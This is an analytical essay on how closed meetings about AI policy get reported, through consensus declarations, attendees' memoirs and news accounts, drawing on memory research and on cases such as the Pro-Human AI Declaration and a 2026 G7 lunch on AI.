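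Much of the drafting happened outside the New Orleans meeting named at the top of the declaration. FLI's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), states that the declaration "was written during multiple in-person workshops" and that the coalition met in New Orleans "to ratify it". NBC News' *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech* (2026) names the American Federation of Teachers, the Progressive Democrats of America and the Congress of Christian Leaders, an evangelical group, among the organisations that drafted it. FLI convened them and ran the process. Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union president, helped to draft the text and signed it but could not get to New Orleans.

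In *Keep the Future Human*, an account for the G20 Interfaith Forum, Richardson gives the participants a larger role, reporting that FLI asked them to identify principles and hoped to have a declaration by the end. The two descriptions are compatible if the workshops produced a draft and the 90 people in New Orleans changed it, but nobody has published the draft, so outsiders cannot tell how much they changed.

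FLI published the declaration on 4 March, five weeks after the meeting. It has a preamble and 33 principles under five headings, from "Keeping Humans in Charge" to "Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies". One principle would prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

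The preamble to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is more combative than the principles. It describes a "race to replace" people in their jobs and relationships, and an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity itself. In the document FLI released, the preamble carries only the institute's name. According to a line below it, the signatories "agree with the spirit of the following principles", so they did not sign the preamble or commit to defending every word of the principles.

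These two lines are easy to miss, and the web version, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), includes the preamble and the principles without them. On the site, the preamble directly follows a list of famous names. A journalist working from that page could easily attribute "race to replace" to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, or to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. Richardson reports that Anthony Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, used the phrase when he opened the New Orleans meeting.

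### What 94 percent approval means

Nguyen reports that even the least popular position in the declaration won the approval of 94 percent of attendees. If all 90 people voted, 85 approved of that position and five did not. The declaration does not mention the five, which position they rejected, or why. The percentage also doesn't show how many people voted. If only 50 did, 47 were in favour and three against, and nobody recorded the opinions of the other 40.

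The figure applies to each principle separately, so it does not show how many people supported the whole declaration. Suppose all 90 people voted on all 33 principles, and up to five rejected each one. If the same five objected every time, the other 85 approved of everything. But if the objections were spread across the group, there could have been enough of them (up to 33 times 5, or 165) for everyone to have rejected at least one principle, even though each principle had at least 94 percent support. The first case is probably much closer to the truth, because most principles presumably did better than the least popular one. FLI could settle this by publishing the full results.

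It is also unclear what wording the attendees approved. FLI and NBC News both say the coalition finalised the declaration after New Orleans. The later changes may have been minor, but even a small change can be important in a text like this. For example, prohibiting superintelligence "until it is safe" is a different policy from prohibiting it "until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe".

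The lowest score among the positions in the New Orleans text is 94 percent, but that figure doesn't cover proposals that failed. Readers know that a principle needed 90 percent support at Asilomar, but neither FLI nor the press has mentioned a threshold for New Orleans. Readers therefore can't tell whether FLI dropped many proposals with lower scores, such as 80 percent, or none.

The principles omit some subjects that people at the meeting agreed on. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show who was at the meeting, told The Verge that the group quickly agreed that AI alone should not control lethal autonomous weapons. No principle mentions such weapons. The closest one opposes AI systems designed to be able to control weapons of mass destruction, a much narrower category. The drafters may have thought that the general principle of "meaningful human control" was enough. If Allen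 remembers correctly, the omission does not mean that the subject was controversial.

FLI had reason to wonder whether the invited activists represented anybody else. Javorsky said as much to The Verge, and the institute commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely American voters on 19–20 February. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 69 percent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence on the declaration's terms, 9 percent disagreed and 22 percent did neither. Public support was strong, but well below the 94 percent or more that the same idea received in New Orleans, probably in large part because the meeting was by invitation. The poll also includes the share who disagreed, a figure readers do not have for the meeting.

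### Signatures from people who were not there

The declaration has been signed by 908 individuals and 313 organisations, according to its website. Even if all 90 attendees signed, 818 of the individuals, or nine in ten, were not at the New Orleans meeting. Some of them helped with the drafting, as Weingarten did, but most probably first saw the text after it was finished, when they could only sign it or ignore it. Their signatures are evidence of how the declaration was received, not of how the meeting went.

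Signatories can include people from a group the host kept out of the meeting. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, is one of the four people named at the top of the website. A reader who saw only the signatories might conclude that the industry took part in the discussion.

Any organisation or "prominent individual" may apply through a form to join the list, and the organisations on it include SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, and a website called sportphotoevents.com. Several appear more than once, so the total may be slightly too high. A missing name is also hard to interpret, because someone who attended and did not sign may have objected to the text, may work for an employer that forbids signatures, or may never have answered the email. The five dissenters could sign in good conscience because signing the document only requires agreement with the spirit of the principles.

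Two signatories added statements of their own. Project Liberty Institute, which works on internet governance, noted that some provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration" before they can become policy. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the American trade union movement, published a supplemental statement. It supports the spirit of the principles and affirms the five headings, but adds eight demands, including stronger collective bargaining rights, and warns against treating the adoption of AI as inevitable. Readers can infer that the labour movement wanted more about work than the coalition was prepared to include, but cannot tell whether anyone proposed it in New Orleans. The published declaration shows differences between its supporters only in these two additions.

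Other hosts avoid the problem by speaking only for themselves. In April 2026, a conference at Asilomar on AI in nuclear and biological security drew more than 100 experts. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out the seven principles that followed. It begins "We, the Secretariat, adopt" and describes the experts' deliberations as the basis for the principles, but the experts did not sign it. A statement in this format carries less weight than one with a thousand signatures, but it makes clear who chose the wording, and none of the experts has to explain a sentence they disliked.

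### Statements from the International Dialogues and Singapore

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a series of small meetings, mainly between senior Chinese and Western scientists. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first one in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Each produced a short statement with a list of signatories. The Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed red lines for AI systems, such as a rule that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

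The statements contain the agreed wording and the signatories' names, but no vote counts or threshold. A vote would mean less in a group this small, where one eminent scientist's refusal to sign would be conspicuous. The process is closer to a diplomatic negotiation, in which people adjust the text until everyone who matters can accept it. The combination of names is often the most informative part. In 2024 it was news that prominent scientists from China and the United States would sign the same sentence about AI systems that copy themselves. The statement cannot show whether they understood "explicit human approval" in the same way.

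The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May 2025, is far longer and came from a larger meeting. About 100 people met in Singapore that April, including researchers from leading American AI companies and from Chinese universities. A planning committee that included Bengio, Russell and FLI co-founder Max Tegmark started with research proposals from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, and from other published lists of priorities. The committee sent participants a draft and revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. The final text is meant to collect points of broad agreement. It divides the research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release.

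The first stages resemble those at Asilomar, but there was no final survey with a fixed threshold. Instead, the committee judged whether there was "broad consensus" from the comments it had received. This method suits a long technical document, since few people would want to vote on every paragraph, but it gives the drafters more discretion, and a participant whose objection the committee rejected would have no vote count to cite.

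The subject also made agreement easier, because a list of research priorities can include one person's favourite topic without anyone else having to give theirs up. Rival companies and governments also have a common interest in some safety research, such as ways to test whether a system is dangerous. It would have been much harder to agree on who should pay for the research, or on what a company should do if the results were bad. A document like this can describe the field very well and still leave out the disputes that matter most to a government deciding whether to regulate.

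### The case for publishing only what was agreed

All these texts can be criticized for leaving out the arguments made at the meeting. A policymaker deciding whether to ban superintelligence would learn more from the best objection raised in New Orleans than from the 900th signature. Still, there are good reasons to publish only the result.

Some meetings could not happen without confidentiality. The people who met in New Orleans belong to organisations that fight each other over most other issues, and their own members might resent any sign of concession. Each group's critics could learn from a list of failed proposals what its allies had wanted and what it had been willing to consider. Even an account of the debate that named no one would be risky. If the only objection to a principle concerned its effect on churches, for example, readers would quickly guess what sort of person had raised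 it.

People also need to be able to change their minds. A participant may argue against a principle, then help to rewrite it and end up supporting it. Publishing the original objection would misrepresent that person's final view, and would make people who had compromised look weaker than those who had refused to. Signing a text lets participants choose the words that others may hold them to, whereas they can't control which of their remarks a rapporteur remembers.

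That commitment can last a long time. According to Nguyen, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis signed or endorsed the Asilomar principles in 2017, and all three went on to run companies that compete to build the most capable AI. One of the principles calls on developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Anyone can now compare these men's conduct with a text they publicly supported, which even a detailed anonymous summary of the meeting would not allow.

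These arguments justify keeping the debate private, but they are a much weaker defence of withholding the vote results. FLI must have counted the votes in New Orleans, since it is hard to see how anyone could otherwise know the lowest score. It could print each principle's score beside it, along with the number of voters and the number of proposals that failed. These figures would not reveal who voted which way. The institute might reply that opponents would seize on the lowest score. They probably would, but that score, 94 percent, still shows broad support.

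## Essays, talks and memoirs by people who attended

The Chatham House Rule lets participants publish what they heard, so anyone who attends a closed meeting under the rule can write their own account of it. Essays, blog posts and memoirs often include details that hosts leave out of summaries and consensus statements, such as which sessions people laughed at and whether the author believed the speakers. But usually nobody checks these accounts against a recording before they are published, so readers depend on one person's memory and on how fairly that person chose what to include.

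Authors protect the other guests to different degrees. Some describe views without naming anyone, some name only the host or themselves, and some tell a story without revealing which meeting it came from.

### Scott Alexander's notes from Asilomar

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, attended the January 2017 conference at which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) settled its 23 Asilomar principles. In *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), posted on the blog a month later, he explains that the conference discouraged detailed descriptions of "who said what", so that guests would not worry about being reported on. He therefore gives ten numbered impressions and credits most views to groups. Most of the economists seemed convinced that technology was already putting people out of work. The "technical people" seemed to think that developers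 could build an AI that is unsure what its reward is and so has less reason to resist being switched off.

Readers can check much of this against *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), a page about the conference published by its host, FLI. The page gives the full programme, names the attendees and links to videos or slides of most talks, which FLI posted with the speakers' approval. Readers can watch the economists' panels to check Alexander's summary of them.

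The programme also shows that human-level AI or superintelligence took up the whole of Saturday, two of the five main sessions, and not just the "afternoon on superintelligence" that Alexander describes the organisers slipping in among safer subjects such as job losses. His description of his lunch table's moderator as a Harvard philosophy professor may also be slightly wrong, since a commenter who consulted the attendees' biographies found nobody who exactly fitted it.

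The lunch is harder to check because the programme lists no video of it. Guests sat at separate tables and discussed the draft principles, most of which Alexander considered "generic platitudes". His friends reported reactions at their tables that ranged from eye-rolling to strong emotion, and his girlfriend told him that people at other tables "did everything short of come to blows". This is second-hand and partly a joke, but it is evidence of heated disagreement over a text whose every line later won at least 90 percent support. FLI's account of the process does not convey how heated the disagreement was.

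Alexander also questioned the agreement he saw. He thought the conference had convinced everyone that everyone else valued research on AI's goals, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". When a friend pointed out that economists who go to AI conferences might be unusual, he looked up a survey of leading economists and found them uncertain, but leaning the same way. Any participant could similarly check whether the attendees' views were typical of their field.

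### Accounts of New Orleans and Athens

Richardson, who wrote about FLI's January 2026 meeting in New Orleans for the G20 Interfaith Forum, names one speaker, FLI's chief executive Anthony Aguirre, who opened the meeting. According to Richardson, Aguirre told the guests that 95 percent of both Democrats and Republicans want AI to be regulated, and argued that many highly capable AI systems operating together would not keep each other safe, because weaker ones could rapidly improve themselves. Richardson gives no source for the 95 percent figure. Aguirre often speaks in public, so readers can compare these remarks with his other statements, and he can object if the account is wrong.

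Richardson names nobody in the three discussions that followed. In the discussion of dignity, "participants stressed" some points and "the group warned" about others. Much of the discussion of wealth and power consists of unattributed assertions, such as that AI's effects on the economy are "profoundly nonlinear". In the discussion of privacy, Richardson credits "the conversation" with comparing the dominant internet platforms to "digital manor houses" in a new feudalism, though one person probably thought of the comparison. The account does not show whether the other guests adopted the idea or merely didn't object to it.

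Richardson does not say whether she was in the room. In one sentence she writes that participants "are being asked" to identify principles, using the present tense as if from notes made during the talk. In another she writes that the "final proclamation" was introduced at the end of the conference, although the coalition finalised the declaration later. Perhaps the guests saw a late draft and she merged the two events.

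Other participants respect confidentiality by reporting their own contributions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (2025) appeared five days after the London meeting, signed by the foundation's managing director, David Norman, and its research director, Lewis Hammond. It covers the two closed sessions, on red lines and on serious incidents, almost entirely through what the foundation contributed. The foundation says it noted that several AI agents could jointly create a danger, such as a biological one, even if each agent's action looked harmless. It also says it highlighted that incidents might spread through networks of agents, much as panic spreads in a market crash.

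The post gives full attribution, and the authors presumably describe their own views correctly. But dozens of experts took part in each session, and the post includes no other guest's argument. Someone reading only this post could conclude that interactions between AI agents were the main subject, and would need the host's reports to correct that impression. It is also unclear what the foundation's representatives said in the room, because several sentences of argument follow each "we noted", and the authors may have added some of them when writing the post.

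Organisations often publish less detailed accounts than attendees do. The Cambridge research centre CSER (2017) reported that all three of its co-founders, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price, spoke at Asilomar, and FLI's programme confirms this. Such posts are reliable about who took part, but they rarely reveal what anyone disagreed about.

### Douglas Hofstadter at Google

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a much fuller account of a closed meeting at the start of her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. In May 2014 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who had recently joined Google, invited Douglas Hofstadter to speak to about 20 of the company's AI engineers. Hofstadter told them he was "terrified". He had supervised Mitchell's doctorate, and his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had drawn several of the engineers into the field.

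Hofstadter feared that machines would produce creativity, and perhaps consciousness, by a few simple tricks, and so devalue what he most admired in people. This worried him more than the possibility that AI would be malicious. At a lecture he gave at the Eastman School of Music, a pianist played a piece by Chopin and one in Chopin's style composed by a computer program called EMI. Many of the music faculty took the program's piece for the real one.

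Mitchell tells this as a scene in which Hofstadter pauses, looks into the engineers' faces, hears no reply and goes on speaking. But according to a note in the book, the quotations after his opening remarks come from an interview she conducted with him after the meeting, and they accurately capture the content and tone of what he told the engineers. The words are Hofstadter's, but the engineers may never have heard them in the form the scene suggests.

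This is a good way to write about a closed meeting, because the main speaker had a chance to explain himself and the author disclosed what she had done. Hofstadter has since expressed the same fear publicly, calling the prospect of AI overtaking people "terrifying" in Amy Jo Kim's podcast episode *Doug Hofstadter*. The interview confirms that he holds this view, but it cannot confirm his wording in 2014.

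The engineers are less protected from errors in the account. Mitchell reports that several expected human-level AI within about 30 years, but she names none of those who replied. She also writes that the audience looked "mystified, embarrassed even", and that nothing Hofstadter described frightened them. She inferred this from 20 faces, so her account would leave out an engineer who was quietly alarmed.

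### Stories from unidentified meetings

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, disclosed less about the meeting he attended. In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, an essay in The Atlantic, Kissinger (2018) recalls "a conference on transatlantic issues" three years earlier. He was about to skip the session on AI, but stayed because the speaker began by describing a computer program that would soon challenge international champions at the board game Go. The opening of the essay identifies neither the conference nor the speaker.

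Fortune (2023) identifies the event as the 2016 Bilderberg Conference, an annual private meeting of influential Europeans and North Americans, and adds that Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, invited Kissinger. That date does not quite fit the essay, which places the talk three years before publication, in 2015. Google's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016, and Bilderberg met that June. A speaker there would more naturally have mentioned the victory than a coming challenge, although AlphaGo did not play the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, until 2017. Either the talk took place in 2015 or Kissinger misremembered part of it.

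In *The Coming Wave* (Suleyman and Bhaskar, 2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and now Microsoft's AI chief, describes a seminar on technological risks that he attended at "a well-known university" shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. A professor with more than two decades of experience showed how cheap DNA synthesisers, machines that print strands of DNA, had become. The professor concluded that one person today probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". The guests squirmed, coughed and raised objections, then joked over pizza at dinner that evening.

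A reader can look up the price of a DNA synthesiser and ask biologists whether the professor's claim is plausible, but can't find out what caveats came with the claim or how good the objections were. Suleyman calls the objections "griping and hedging", but they included the serious arguments that dangerous diseases might be difficult to create and that somebody could secure the databases and the equipment. Another guest might have described the same few minutes as experts correcting an exaggeration. That guest would find it hard to reply, because outsiders don't know which seminar it was, and identifying it could expose the professor.

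Suleyman also uses the story to introduce what he calls the "pessimism-aversion trap", the tendency to look away from frightening possibilities. Just before it, he describes an earlier talk in a boardroom on the American West Coast, where he told roughly a dozen technology leaders that AI would destroy jobs and that "the pitchforks are coming". They stared blankly and then dismissed the warning. Suleyman writes that he had made the book's argument behind closed doors for a decade. Some of those audiences presumably took it more seriously, but describing them would not have illustrated the trap as well.

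In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Suleyman said he had always felt like "the weirdo in the corner" who raises the alarm. Yet by his own account, he stayed silent at the seminar and later joined in the joking. People are less likely to invent details that make them look bad, so his silence is one of the more believable parts of the story.

### How much of a conversation people remember

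All these authors had to remember conversations. To measure how well people do that, psychologists record a conversation, wait, ask the participants to recall everything in it, and count how many of the recorded ideas they mention. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin reviewed these studies and found that people typically recall between 0 and 20 percent of the ideas.

People forget much of a conversation within minutes. Samp and Humphreys had people solve a problem together for five minutes, then tested them five minutes later. They recalled the gist of 14 percent of the ideas. Stafford and Daly used a seven-minute chat and the same delay with 128 people, who recalled 10 percent on average, with individual results ranging from nothing to 40 percent. Ross and Sicoly waited three or four days, and their participants recalled 6 percent of what they themselves had said and 3 percent of what the other person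 had said.

These were short conversations in laboratories, and people at a workshop have more reason to pay attention. But as a rough guide, someone who remembers 3 percent of a two-hour, 18,000-word discussion remembers about 540 words' worth. An essay written without notes that fills several pages with one afternoon's debate should make a reader suspicious. The difference in how well people remember their own remarks and other people's also suggests that the Cooperative AI Foundation's approach, though one-sided, covers the part of a meeting that authors remember best.

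People can forget most of a conversation without misremembering the rest. When they recall freely, they tend to leave out what they are unsure of, so a longer delay seems to make their reports shorter without making them much less accurate. Miller and colleagues found errors in only 7 percent of what people recalled. But Ross and Sicoly found that only 56 percent of the statements people attributed to their partner were accurate. The most common mistakes were attributing to the partner things they had read before the conversation or conclusions they had drawn themselves. Guests at AI workshops often know each other's papers, so a participant may "remember" a colleague saying something the colleague only wrote. A participant may also mistake their own inference from a colleague's remarks for something the colleague said.

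People also forget who said something faster than they forget what was said, and they fill the gap with guesses. They tend to credit a remark about the law to a lawyer instead of a doctor, and to confuse speakers who belong to the same social group. At a meeting on AI risk, they might credit a warning about extinction to whoever is best known for such warnings. Alexander's habit of writing "an economist" helps here, because the description stays true even if he mixed up two economists.

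Exact wording is the hardest thing to reproduce. People can often tell a true quotation from a paraphrase when shown both, but they can rarely produce the quotation unaided. They remember jokes and out-of-place remarks better than routine ones. A listener would likely remember a professor's sentence about killing a billion people but forget the qualifications around it.

### John Dean and the Nixon tapes

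In *John Dean's Memory* (1981), the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared Dean's Watergate testimony with transcripts of two of the meetings it described. Neisser found the testimony a better test of memory than laboratory conversations, which matter little to the people who have them. Dean's conversations had mattered a great deal, and President Nixon had taped some of them. Dean's statement to the Senate committee in June 1973 ran to 245 pages and described dozens of meetings. He had prepared it without notes or a diary, using newspaper clippings to work out what he had been doing at each point.

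The earlier meeting took place on 15 September 1972, the day a grand jury charged seven men, none of them senior, over the Watergate break-in. Nine months later, Dean testified that Nixon began by asking him to sit down, praised his work and seemed pleased that the case had stopped with Gordon Liddy, one of the seven. The transcript of the opening contains none of this. Dean also recalled warning Nixon that the affair might one day unravel, but he had actually predicted that "nothing is going to come crashing down". Nixon did compliment him later in the meeting for putting his fingers in the leaks, but Dean forgot that phrase.

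Dean remembered a meeting on 21 March 1973, three months before he testified, much better. For the first hour he mostly delivered a prepared report, and he recalled its gist well. He came close to quoting his own line about a "cancer" on the presidency, but added a warning he had not given, that it would kill the president. Nixon's chief of staff, Bob Haldeman, then joined them for about 45 minutes, and Dean forgot that part almost completely. Nixon had said several times that he could find a million dollars for the burglars, who were demanding money. Dean remembered this but placed it in a meeting eight days earlier.

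Neisser concluded that Dean remembered what he had rehearsed, what others had repeated and what he wished had happened. Dean also remembered the general situation correctly. Neisser invented the word "repisodic" for a memory that feels like one event but stands for a series of similar ones.

Requests for detail made Dean's account less accurate. When Senator Howard Baker pressed him for Nixon's exact words on 15 September, Dean at first admitted that Nixon's pleasure was "an inference of mine". He eventually supplied a remark and agreed that it was close to the exact language, but it is not in the transcript. An author whose editor asks for a livelier scene may feel similar pressure.

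The study covers only one person and two conversations, and Dean was an unusual case. He was ambitious, his testimony was historic, and Neisser guessed that he reconstructed more than most people would. But most people who describe closed meetings also care how they come across.

### Essays written months or years later

The accounts differ widely in how long their authors waited and in what else survives.

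| Account | Time from meeting to publication | Quotes other people in the room? | Record that could settle a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Five days | No | The host's transcripts, which are not public |
| Slate Star Codex | One month | A few words | Videos of most talks, but not of the lunch |
| Richardson | At least five weeks | Short phrases | None public |
| Kissinger | Two or three years | Paraphrases the speaker | None public |
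| Suleyman and Bhaskar | More than three years | One striking sentence | His slides, for the boardroom talk only |
| Mitchell's book | Five years | At length | Her later interview with Hofstadter |

The two books were among the slowest to appear, yet they contain the most vivid scenes. Research on memory would suggest that later accounts are less vivid. Mitchell's account is vivid because an interview supplied most of the words. Suleyman's quotation from the professor may be accurate because the remark was so startling, but it is safest to assume that it preserves the professor's claim but not the exact wording.

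Recollections of predictions need the most care. Dean remembered giving a warning that he only later wished he had given. AI has advanced so quickly since the mid-2010s that people who gave warnings then now look wiser than those who dismissed them. A participant writing today therefore has a motive to remember being worried and to remember the others at the meeting as complacent. Suleyman may well have warned the people in the boardroom exactly as he describes. The dated slides would show what he predicted, but not how his audience reacted.

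A scene may also combine several meetings. Suleyman must have attended many discussions of technological risk, and the coughing, the excuses and the pizza may come from different days. If so, he could still be right that people in his industry avoided the subject, just as Dean was right about the cover-up. His story is better evidence of that avoidance than of what happened at one university.

Repeating a story strengthens the memory of it but doesn't make the details reliable. The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* traces a book that Kissinger wrote with Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher back to the talk about Go, so Kissinger had good reason to keep telling that story. The talk probably did arouse his interest, but the year is the kind of detail that Dean got wrong. Stanley and Benjamin found that details that appear in only some of a person's retellings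 are more likely to be false, so it is worth comparing an author's versions when there are several.

Notes made at the time help with much of this because they record the date and some of the wording, and do not fade as memories do. Lamb and colleagues compared audio recordings of experienced investigators interviewing children about possible abuse with the investigators' supposedly verbatim notes. The notes left out 25 percent of the important details the children gave, but almost never added anything false. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin therefore expect notes written soon after a conversation to be incomplete but mostly correct.

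The investigators also left out 57 percent of their own utterances, including questions that had prompted the children's answers. Such omissions could matter a good deal at a meeting on AI risk, where people often reason from hypotheticals. A guest might write down "we would lose control within a year" but omit the question, which began "Suppose someone stole the model". The quotation would be accurate but would present a conditional answer as a forecast.

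Note-takers also miss things. Alexander admits that one panel's discussion moved on while he was looking up a statistic for a question. Talking a meeting over at dinner can make the parts nobody mentions harder to recall, so an account written the next morning may already reflect what the group chose to talk about.

Authors rarely say whether they took notes. They could do so without identifying anyone, and one sentence on where the quotations came from, like Mitchell's, would let readers judge how far to trust the wording.

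## News reports based on people who were in the room

Journalists who are not invited to a closed meeting can still reconstruct it from notes, documents or interviews with people who attended. A reporter can question several people within hours and compare their versions, an advantage over an essay one participant writes from memory years later. But the reporter did not hear the conversation, and the people who describe it have their own reasons for talking.

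### How reporters put an account together

The reporter first has to find out who attended. Governments often release a guest list or let photographers in for the first few minutes, so the reporter knows whom to call. At a private workshop, the first guest who talks may also have to reveal who else was there, which the Chatham House Rule forbids. Some guests never return the call, and those who do may want credit for a proposal or another hearing for an argument they lost. A reporter who reaches five of 30 guests therefore has a self-selected sample.

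Reporters also collect whatever exists in writing. A guest may share notes, which preserve details that people soon forget but are far from complete. A company or government that hosted or took part in the meeting may issue a summary, called a readout. A company may also hand out the text of its chief executive's speech, which gives reporters exact wording, but only from one speaker, who may have departed from the script.

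Before publishing, a reporter normally asks the people and organisations concerned about the main claims. A company that "declined to comment" has neither confirmed nor denied them. It may be keeping a promise of confidentiality, or the claims may be true and embarrassing. "Did not immediately respond" may mean only that the reporter emailed an hour before the story appeared.

Reporters and unnamed sources also have to agree on how the source will be described. "A person in the room" heard the conversation. "A person with knowledge of the discussions" may have been there too, but could be an aide who later read a colleague's memo. A person "familiar with" someone's thinking can describe only what that person intended. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) cites a diplomat familiar with French President Emmanuel Macron's thinking for the claim that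 he planned to push for European access to the most advanced models at a summit. This is evidence of what Macron wanted, but he may have changed his mind at the summit.

### The G7 lunch at Évian

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, held the summit at Évian-les-Bains in the French Alps. On its last day, 17 June 2026, Macron hosted a working lunch on AI for the other leaders, including Donald Trump, and the heads of about a dozen technology companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all spoke. The lunch was closed to the press.

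Reporters had an unusually good reason to ask what happened. Five days earlier, the US government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had switched them off worldwide to comply. Amodei sat opposite Trump, among allies who had just lost access to the models.

Several outlets published accounts based on very different sources. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, the business channel CNBC spoke to two people "with knowledge of the discussions", used a third for one point, and received a briefing from OpenAI. POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* draws on interviews and readouts from five attendees, and on detailed notes that one participant shared. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*, published the same day, bases its description of the discussion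 on one named person, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. Axios' *New global order*, published three days later, reports having "confirmed key remarks" by Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, but does not explain how. The Associated Press interviewed Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, in a story that Newsday (2026) carried.

| Account | Sources described | Who proposed US leadership? | Did the room agree? | Did the suspension of Anthropic's models come up? |
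|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC, as told by The Next Web | Two unnamed people, a third on one point, an OpenAI briefing | Amodei and Hassabis | Canada's prime minister agreed that the US could lead | Not reported |
| POLITICO | Five people present, one person's notes, several people by name | Nobody identified | Yes, on reining in the most capable models, with some sceptics on standards | Not "head-on", according to one guest |
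| Axios, same day | Lehane, by name | Nobody identified, but Lehane said the US would lead | A "coalescing", according to Lehane | Not reported |
| Axios, three days later | Not described | Hassabis, in a quotation | All three executives wanted democracies to work together | Not reported |
| Associated Press, in Newsday | Gomez and Macron, by name | Nobody identified | "We need something", according to Gomez | Macron described a plea for access, but not when he made it |

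Reports differ even on the number of guests. POLITICO counted 11 chief executives, while The Next Web's guest list, taken from CNBC, covers 12 companies. Both are probably right, because Meta sent its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, instead of its chief executive.

### Who wanted the United States to lead

Two unnamed sources told CNBC that Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. Only one of them gave details of Amodei's proposal, saying he wanted countries to cooperate on "structured access" to the most capable models, on trade in chips that excludes China, and on threats such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

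The quotations that Axios published later partly confirm this. Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies, but a standards body has a much narrower role than a coalition that also decides who may buy chips. In his only quotation, Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" and did not say who should be in charge. CNBC's "US-led coalition" may therefore combine two proposals that differed more than the phrase suggests. The claim that Amodei wanted the United States to lead still depends on the unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

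The other leaders' responses are harder to determine. Lehane told reporters that leaders from outside the United States had acknowledged that the country "certainly could play the lead role" in setting standards, but he works for an American company that would benefit from that acknowledgment. One of CNBC's two original sources and the third person said that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, agreed. Carney's office did not immediately respond.

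The host's version leaves out American leadership. In Macron (2026), *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, the plan is a platform on which "a number of democracies" would set common standards, with no country in charge. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral and was at the lunch, was suspicious and told POLITICO that owning and enforcing the standards is one way to become "unassailable" in other countries. The published accounts are good evidence that people from American-owned companies asked for US leadership, but rather poor evidence that the other governments accepted it.

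### What everyone supposedly agreed on

POLITICO, citing five attendees, reported that the leaders and executives "agreed" that the West should come together to rein in the most capable models and keep China at bay. Five is a good number of sources for a story written on the day, but it is less than a quarter of the people in the room, who numbered at least 22: the seven leaders, the 12 company representatives and the three American cabinet secretaries who joined Trump. The five may include guests whom the article quotes by name, such as Mensch and Victor Riparbelli of the British company Synthesia.

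Other participants described a weaker agreement. Macron reported a "broad consensus" that international cooperation was necessary. Gomez told the Associated Press, "I think the consensus was we need something." Gomez's version is the safest for a writer to use about Évian, because it is compatible with all the other accounts.

The word "agreed" also leaves out a difference between the executives' remarks. Altman said that once guardrails are in place, "we must err toward human liberty" and let people everywhere work out how to use the technology. CNBC's source said Amodei wanted structured access and a chip supply closed to China. A government could try to do some of both, for example by restricting only the most dangerous models, but it would have to decide which models those were, and the two men would probably disagree about that.

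The accounts also cover different subjects. Macron began his summary of the session with protecting children online, then turned to labelling AI-generated content, and then to frontier models. Lehane also mentioned children's safety. POLITICO does not, but it reports that Trump talked about an uncle who had been an engineer at MIT and about the ceasefire with Iran. POLITICO's choice is understandable, because by June 2026 a quarrel over frontier models was fresher news than children's safety. But a reader of its article would get the wrong idea of how the leaders spent their two hours.

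Macron's account of the AI discussion described the platform accurately but left out China, which the platform was partly meant to exclude. He spoke only of "authoritarian regimes". The participant's leaked notes, which POLITICO saw, record several mentions of China, and Riparbelli said on the record that the G7 countries and their allies had to win the race. Macron had reason to be tactful, since the G7 had held a video conference with China the week before, and he had just promised it a seat in later talks on the world economy.

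### Did anyone mention the suspended models?

Mensch gave the clearest answer. When POLITICO asked him by phone whether the suspension had come up, he said, "No, it wasn't addressed head-on." He said the group had approached it through the interdependence of supply chains, meaning countries that need each other's products have a reason not to cut each other off.

It is hard to prove that nobody said something during a lunch of more than two hours, because a guest may have missed it while talking to a neighbour. The other accounts add little, since an article that doesn't mention the suspension coming up at the lunch may come from a reporter who didn't ask about it. Mensch is a fairly good witness, though, because he played the matter down despite having a motive to exaggerate it. His company sells Europeans an alternative to American AI, and a scene in which angry leaders confronted Trump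 would have been excellent advertising for it.

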